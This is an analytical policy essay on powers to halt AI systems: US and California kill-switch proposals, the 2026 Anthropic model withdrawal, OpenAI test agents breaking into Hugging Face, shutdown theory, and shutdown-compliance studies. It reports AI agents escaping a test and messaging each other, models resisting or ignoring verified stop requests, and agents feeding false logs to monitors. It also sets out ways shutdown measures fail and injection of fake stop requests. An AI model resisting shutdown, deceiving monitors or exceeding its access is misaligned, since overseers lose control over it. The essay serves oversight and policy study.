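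Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the emergency power as one to slow or shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text limits the power to cases where the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has already occurred, but it defines incidents to include much more than catastrophes. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage qualifies. So does a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or entering a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

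Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent raises its own spending limit from $5,000 to $6,000. The bill lists altering operational rules without authorisation as an example of loss of control, so this could count as an incident even though the damage is trivial. The order would still have to be proportionate, which here might mean suspending one account. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

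If the Secretary ordered a complete shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The model would stay off throughout. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, all of it dependent on the model, would lose about $960 million in that week. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

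Meanwhile the company would have to preserve the model weights and the operating data, and tell users how the order affected them. Investigators could take testimony under oath and subpoena documents, and the Attorney General could sue. The bill has no procedure for deciding when the system may run again. That matters because Anthropic got its models back in stages in June, after it trained a filter against the weakness that worried the government.

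By 5 October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. If it lapses, he will be in a better position to revive it, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among the proposals for AI kill switches.

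### California's second attempt

S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed the duty much earlier. Before it began training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", whether or not it ever sold access. The duty would therefore have applied to unreleased models like the one in the July incident. But the bill would not have given any official an emergency power like the one Homeland Security would get.

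*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised S.B. 1047, and that critics objected to its "technically infeasible requirements". The bill's shutdown clause covered only what remained under the developer's control, so it did not require developers to recall copies of a model that strangers had downloaded, which no developer can do. Two of these companies were later involved in the July incident, when Hugging Face had to stop OpenAI's agents itself.

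Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as part of its background AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order asked experts to consider a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains, but did not require one.

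The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to act. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The federal bill would allow 15 days, so the only authority that can issue an order could be unaware of an incident for too long.

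The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation group METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

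Congress could limit what he achieves. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might then keep its power to order a shutdown but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to order one. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

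### What Perez would add

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts railway station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that a stop is an institution as well as a device. The riders had the button, needed no permission to press it, and could see the danger without expertise.

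None of this can be taken for granted with AI, so Perez asks four questions about any system for stopping it: what people can interrupt, who may order an interruption, what evidence justifies the order, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

The federal bill answers the first two questions fairly well. It lists what the company must be able to interrupt and names the official who can order it. It defines the incidents but is vaguer about evidence, because it doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be that one has happened. On the fourth question, it relies mainly on the company's own report. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI traced it, but the bill gives victims no formal way to request a stop and outside evaluators no role.

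Perez proposes a legal duty to keep AI agents stoppable at every site where someone can halt them. In the wholesaler's case, the duty would fall on the wholesaler and the cloud firm as well as the AI company. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. The government would also get an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure level, so it could turn to a data centre if the AI company refused. Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

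In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer, Bhargava, says few companies would reach the federal bill's threshold. According to the same interview, some businesses already put similar provisions in their contracts with AI vendors. Such a contract can give the wholesaler a way to stop the system that it wouldn't otherwise have, but it does nothing for the hospitals waiting for gloves.

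Having several firms that can halt an AI system helps most when any one of them can do it alone. If three firms each had an independent 80 percent chance of obeying an order to halt it, the chance that at least one would obey is 99.2 percent. If the system had spread so far that all three had to act, the chance would fall to about 51 percent. The firms also may not be independent. Google runs its models largely in its own data centres, so an order to the data centre would reach the same management that had refused to stop the model.

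Feldgoise and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, say that before officials issue an order, they need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure will end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In July, OpenAI took four days to find where the incident was coming from. A stronger shutdown power can't shorten that search, but a regulator can prepare some of the other answers. It could keep a list of night-time contacts at every large cloud firm, and agree in advance on the evidence each firm would send to prove that it had stopped a server.

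### Too weak and too strong

Supporters of a stop built into the chips can object that a mandated switch still relies on the company's own engineers to use it. Perez's infrastructure power reduces this reliance, but someone at the data centre still has to cooperate or let officers in. The AI system may also resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that researchers have already caught models copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling kill switches. A legal duty can make a company design its controls against such behaviour, but the design may still fail.

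This objection is serious when a company faces ruin or a system has escaped, but much less so in the everyday case where a company wants to stop its model and can't do so cleanly. A law could begin to correct that within months, while a switch built into the chips would take years to arrive.

Those who trust courts and ordinary regulators have the opposite worry. Stan (2026) writes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A Secretary could shut down a company's main product over a minor breach of an operating rule, then personally consider the company's first appeal. The company could go to court, but it might lose customers in the meantime. The proportionality requirement would help its case, but perhaps not soon enough. The Secretary could also change by rule which companies the law covers.

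Even without such a law, however, the government has power over AI companies. The June directive came with no published text or stated legal basis, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest when the government asked it to. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would provide more of a process than either company got, including a report to Congress after every order. But it wouldn't stop an administration from using export controls again whenever the new procedure seemed inconvenient. To protect companies as well as the public, Congress would have to require the government to use the new procedure in such cases, and should probably set a short deadline for the court.

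### Testing the switch

A written shutdown plan is poor evidence that a company can carry it out. In a useful drill, an outside evaluator would choose the start time, perhaps three in the morning, when the engineers who built the controls are asleep. The evaluator could set up a dummy wholesaler whose agent places fake orders for gloves, then tell the company to suspend that account and nothing else. The evaluator should measure the time until the agent's last action, including any requests left in its queue, and check that no backup restarts the agent an hour later.

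Some drills would have to interrupt the real service, because otherwise a company may never discover that a hospital's fallback doesn't work. Ten minutes offline would cost our $50 billion company only about $950,000 in revenue. Other drills should test whether the company's staff can stop a model that resists. Evaluators could run a copy of the model in an isolated network and instruct it to keep itself running by any means available while staff try to shut it down.

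A few successful drills would prove little. A switch that failed 14 percent of the time would still pass twenty drills in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 drills without a failure. Companies could run that many drills by shutting off single accounts, but not by shutting down their whole service, so confidence in a complete shutdown would have to come partly from inspecting how it works. A drill also cannot show that a company would obey a shutdown order if it expected to stay offline for a year.

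The federal bill does little to encourage such tests. Its shutdown standards would be voluntary, and Homeland Security would have to verify that a system had stopped only after an emergency order. Because the bill excludes structured testing from its definition of an incident, a company would not have to report that its model sabotaged a shutdown during a drill. The exclusion protects companies from being punished for looking for problems. A duty to report failed drills confidentially would also protect them, and the regulator would learn that a shutdown mechanism was faulty before it needed to use it.

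## How well existing powers have stopped AI systems

Twice in the summer of 2026, outsiders had to stop a leading developer's AI models without a switch in the chips. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that it wanted to keep selling. In July, Hugging Face expelled agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. Both efforts at least partly worked, but neither involved a company that defied a legal order.

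### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night to say it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

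Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Fable was still online when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing either model. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

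Anthropic held out against a request and a telephoned deadline, then obeyed a written order that it thought was mistaken. That is better evidence for the force of law than voluntary cooperation would have been. But Anthropic lost fairly little by obeying, since its other models stayed on sale, and it had good reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It relied on federal contracts and had recently filed papers for a stock market listing, which open hostility could have obstructed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A company ordered to shut down everything it sells permanently would have much less to lose by refusing.

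The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

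Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

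A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation. That argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it.

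Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

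Anthropic took both models offline before anyone had settled whether the order was lawful. The stop was quick because the company chose to obey first and argue afterwards. A more stubborn company could have kept the models online while it asked a judge to suspend the order.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws in later tests, and that every model the company tried could reproduce a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. An outside security expert who had seen Amazon's report told Axios that the government's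 response seemed out of line with it. If Anthropic and the expert are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little, because attackers could have used another model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models.

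No published standard set out what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States resorts to blunt tools because it has neither a trusted process for judging such risks nor proportionate remedies.

A simple switch in the chips would have been even less selective than the directive, because it can't distinguish a Canadian user from an American one, or Fable from an older model running on the same machines. It would also have stopped more. The directive restricted access by foreigners, so Anthropic could have kept running both models for its American employees.

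### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI had the power to stop its agents in July but didn't see a reason to use it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

The first warning came weeks earlier, in late May, when a team at the company noticed an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

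Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the store of software components they had been using to communicate. The next day responders discovered that someone had taken control of the store, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But incident leaders did not yet grasp the significance of the agents messaging each other. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents began to reach the public internet through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

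Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it used a language model to pick out the serious warnings among its routine security alerts. Its staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, a week after the intrusion had ended, it linked this activity to the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents.

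Hugging Face needed no court order or licence to remove the intruding agents from its own machines. But it could not stop them at their source, and they had also attacked at least one other company's service.

When Hugging Face tried to work out what the intruders had done, it first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Any licensing system that made such models harder to run would need an exception for defenders that they could use even on a weekend.

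The models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled throughout, so anyone who could halt those chips could have ended the attack if they had known about it. If OpenAI had been required to report alerts like the one on 27 June within 48 hours, a regulator could have known by 29 June, nine days before the agents reached the internet again. That would have taken a reporting rule and a regulator who understood the report, neither of which depends on control of the chips.

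OpenAI now wants to rely less on the judgement of whoever is on call. It told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures might have prevented the July attack, but the company would still decide which issues count as severe.

### What stopped 1,213 earlier systems

Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read 1,400 incidents and recorded what, if anything, had stopped each system. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

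Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972, or about 80 percent, involved no stop. In one, in 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The shopping centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez's rules don't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so the 80 percent includes many cases in which someone acted too late.

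Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies withdrew 76 themselves, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Automatic technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in the other 972 cases. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of a legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

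| Kind of case | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *The same 632 cases by autonomy* | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row gives only limited support for a hardware stop. Agents mostly lacked the technology, but only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Another 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, which need a better way to stop on the spot rather than a licence for chips in a data centre.

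A chip licence would do even less about the 506 legal gaps, because in these cases a means of stopping the system generally existed already. A law creating the licence would also authorise someone to refuse it, but a legislature could grant the same authority over existing controls without waiting for new chips.

The true share of systems that nobody stops may be lower than 80 percent, because a system that someone stops quietly, before it does any damage, rarely gets into an incident database. The two language models' labels for what had stopped a system matched in about 80 percent of cases, but their labels for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases in which the labels matched and found that five needed correcting. The labels for autonomy were among the least reliable.

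The split between law and technology also depends on how Perez coded deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms. Perez counted them as legal gaps, while acknowledging that nobody can reliably screen for them in advance. A coder who considered the lack of reliable screening the main obstacle would move many cases into the technology category.

The data end in May 2026, before either of the summer's cases, and include only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a robotaxi drove away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The study therefore provides very little evidence about systems that try to evade control.

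It also can't show how often companies obey orders to stop a system, because Perez recorded what stopped each system, not every order given. If a company had defied a judge and kept its system running, the incident would appear among the 972, alongside cases that involved no judge. The 99 stops ordered by courts and agencies show that such orders can work, but they don't give a success rate.

### The stop laws already in force

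Neither of the summer's stops relied on a law written specifically for AI. Perez's survey includes seven instruments with binding stop provisions, but only three target a running system, while the others target a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

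The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The people assigned to oversee a system can use the button, and a business must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button, but national regulators can order a system that breaks the rules to be withdrawn or recalled. They may give the operator up to fifteen working days to act.

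If a provider of a general-purpose model disobeys, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. That is a large fine, but a company might accept it to keep its main product running for a year.

South Korea comes closer to giving officials the power to shut down AI systems. Under an older law, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same law only lets a minister recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function that the company never built. Korea's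 newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement the shutdown.

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national ones. Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can also require a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can act on a risk of serious harm before an incident occurs.

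Companies' own policies don't fill the gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say when they would delay or withhold a model, but Perez found nothing in their safety frameworks about halting one already in operation.

Most countries haven't created legal powers to halt AI systems, so this record doesn't show that such powers have failed. Legislators could do much more through law without new hardware. Still, supporters of a hardware stop can fairly object that the legal system they are asked to trust mostly doesn't exist yet.

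### Cutting the electricity

If a company won't stop a model, officials might try to cut the model's power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that American authorities could not lawfully do so fast enough. The paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps, to be tried when the other five have failed.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
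|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or business using the system | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud firm | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
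| 5. Force network firms to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, shared data centres | Officials miss one connection, or the legal powers don't fit |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't switch the agent off, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

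A power cut would be most useful in a case like this, where the danger is serious but the machines' location is known. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. But Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

They identify five ways in which a power shutdown could fail. The machines may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less compute than training it and can be done at smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous sites. The legal powers and the roles of the institutions that would have to use them are uncertain. Backup power could also keep the machines running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

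Those two events weaken the case for relying on the utility. To be sure of stopping the machines, someone also has to enter the building and shut down the backup supply. If the operator refuses, officials need a court order. Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route and cutting grid power a weak fallback.

A chip licence would have an advantage here, because a chip without a valid licence stops even if the generators are running. The authority would need to know which chip to refuse, but not which building it was in. But in the Brown example the falsified logs would probably mislead the licensing authority too, and the licence wouldn't help officials agree that the agent was out of control. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision, which is the problem hardware would help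 with.

### Companies that don't want to stop

The best evidence on how companies respond to orders they don't want to follow comes from outside AI. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a US court ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways of paying. As Perez recounts, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, limited where they could appear and added a warning screen that the judge found was designed to deter users. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the dispute.

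Apple complied in a way that protected its income, without ever openly refusing to obey, and the dispute over whether this was enough has lasted years. An AI company might similarly take a model off the market but keep using it internally, or retrain it slightly and call it a new model. A basic chip licence wouldn't prevent either, because the company would still need its chips for permitted work.

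It is also hard to verify that a company has obeyed an order to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and the threat of prosecution for perjury gives executives a reason to tell the truth. But Perez notes that an outsider can't easily check that every copy is gone.

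A pending lawsuit could put much more pressure on AI companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

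Such an order would require the companies to give up far more than the government asked of Anthropic in June, so their response would be strong evidence about whether law can halt an unwilling developer. If the court dismisses the suit because existing law doesn't authorise a halt, the dismissal will reveal a gap in the law but won't show whether the companies would have obeyed an order. The suit concerns future development, so today's models might keep running even if it fully succeeds.

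### What would settle the question

The most informative event would be a valid order to stop a model critical to a company's business. Observers would need to know when the order arrived, when the last chip stopped running the model, and what persuaded the company to comply. They would also need someone inside the data centre to confirm the stop. One case still wouldn't be enough, because another company might have a more determined chief executive or better lawyers.

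A public register should list all stop orders, including those that companies obeyed late, evaded or successfully challenged. People could then work out what share of all stop orders Perez's 99 ordered stops represent, and compare routine cases with those that threatened a company's survival.

Governments could learn something sooner by running an exercise. They could rent part of a data centre, run a harmless model there and have a team play a company that refuses to stop it. Half the chips would have firmware that stops them working unless their licence is renewed, and the rest would be ordinary chips. Officials would try to stop the ordinary chips by getting a court order, entering the building and cutting the power, including the generators. The authority would try to stop the licensed chips by refusing to renew their licences. The team playing the company should be free to tamper with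 the licensed chips, hide the model or move it elsewhere.

If officials stopped the ordinary chips within hours, the licence would look much less necessary for data centres they can reach. If they were still arguing with lawyers when the licences ran out, the licence's supporters would have the evidence that the cases so far don't provide. Officials should start without knowing which machines are running the model, because in July identifying them took longer than the attack.

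## Whether more capable AI strengthens the case for a hardware stop

More capable AI could make a hardware stop both more necessary and less effective. A system that is better at hacking and planning may get around a shutdown that depends on its operator's software. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, and a licence built into new chips can't stop a system that runs on a few old ones.

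### Why a machine might let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine that is trying to help someone should let that person switch it off. The machine is considering an action but isn't sure the person would benefit. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

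Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent is considering a large order. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the order is worth +10 to the wholesaler and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Ordering at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If a manager who never makes mistakes reviews the order, only a good order goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does best to wait and leave the switch alone, because the manager's decision gives it information it didn't have.

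If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the manager is wrong 10 percent of the time, the expected value of waiting is 5. At 40 percent, which is also the agent's own chance of being wrong, it falls to 2, the same as ordering at once. In this example, waiting is better only if the manager makes mistakes less often than the agent would, so an agent that is 99 percent sure of an order gains from waiting only if the manager is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

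As a machine's judgement improves, it has less reason to wait for its human overseers unless they improve too. That does no harm if the machine's confidence is justified, but an overconfident machine will bypass its off switch when the switch is most needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The danger is that a very capable system would treat competent adults like the toddler.

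Their fuller model is more encouraging, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In that model, a manager who misjudges 12 percent of orders that could gain or lose 10 would misjudge fewer than 2 percent of those that could gain or lose 20. But this requires the manager to understand what is at stake, which may be difficult when the machine knows much more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where each side has private information, and finds that giving either side more of it can make the machine wait more often or less often.

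Engineers can't solve the problem by making the machine permanently uncertain. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, a machine that is too uncertain asks for permission so often that it is no longer useful. The original result also assumes that the machine is trying to do what the person wants. A machine that pursues a fixed goal of its own would treat the switch as an obstacle to that goal.

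*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers a wider class of agents, which includes any that know they have a shutdown button and can interfere with it. An agent's "preferences" can simply be a pattern in its choices. Thornley proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get someone to press it.

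A useful agent will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers to find more. It might find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it is neutral between finding two facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to two in a short one to be consistent. It can be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the rest it has a reason to care how long it runs.

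Thornley also proves that a patient agent will accept a loss now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. Companies want patient agents because managing a long project requires giving up something today for a better result next week, but the same patience could lead an agent to spend an hour disabling the button.

A safe agent is still possible under these results, but it would have to break at least one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley is exploring agents that can't rank some outcomes against each other. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the argument shows as much as people think. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI might similarly prefer to continue its work unless someone tells it to stop. Its goals might also include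 people's welfare, which would give it a reason to accept being shut down before it caused a catastrophe.

Thorstad also warns that the technical solutions researchers have proposed impose a high "safety tax" by making the model perform worse. A developer facing strong competition may be unwilling to accept that loss of performance. A stop outside the model would avoid it, which favours hardware. Such a stop wouldn't change what the agent prefers, but it could prevent the agent from acting on that preference. Thornley's results apply only when the agent can affect its chance of being shut down. Under a chip licence, the agent might still affect that chance by deceiving the people who decide whether to renew the licence.

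### How often current models fail to stop

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up to one leading study.

Rates of noncompliance are low in more realistic settings. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software work and let the models check whether each request came from their operator. Across seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of responses on one set of standard tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in sessions with real developers. No model complied every time, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7 percent. If 700 agents received a stop request and 1.4 percent ignored it, about ten would keep working.

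These results don't show that more capable models resist more. The three models with the highest average resistance rates were Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, all of which have open weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 complied at least 99.7 percent of the time in every setting. Training may affect resistance more than capability does.

Most models complied less often when they could not check who had sent the request. Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23 percent. Its caution was useful in another test, in which Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files the models had to read. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 fakes, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. If a model obeys every stop request, anyone who can insert text into what it reads can stop it.

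A signed request solves that problem, as it does for chip licences, but a model may still disobey it. In the real developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

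That is worrying in an agent with access to a bank account, but it falls far short of defeating a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues tested whether models agree to stop, and an operator can usually end the program without the model's agreement. To keep running, an agent that refused would also have to get past the operator's controls.

### Whether ordinary security can hold

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results that make those controls look much less dependable. Two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

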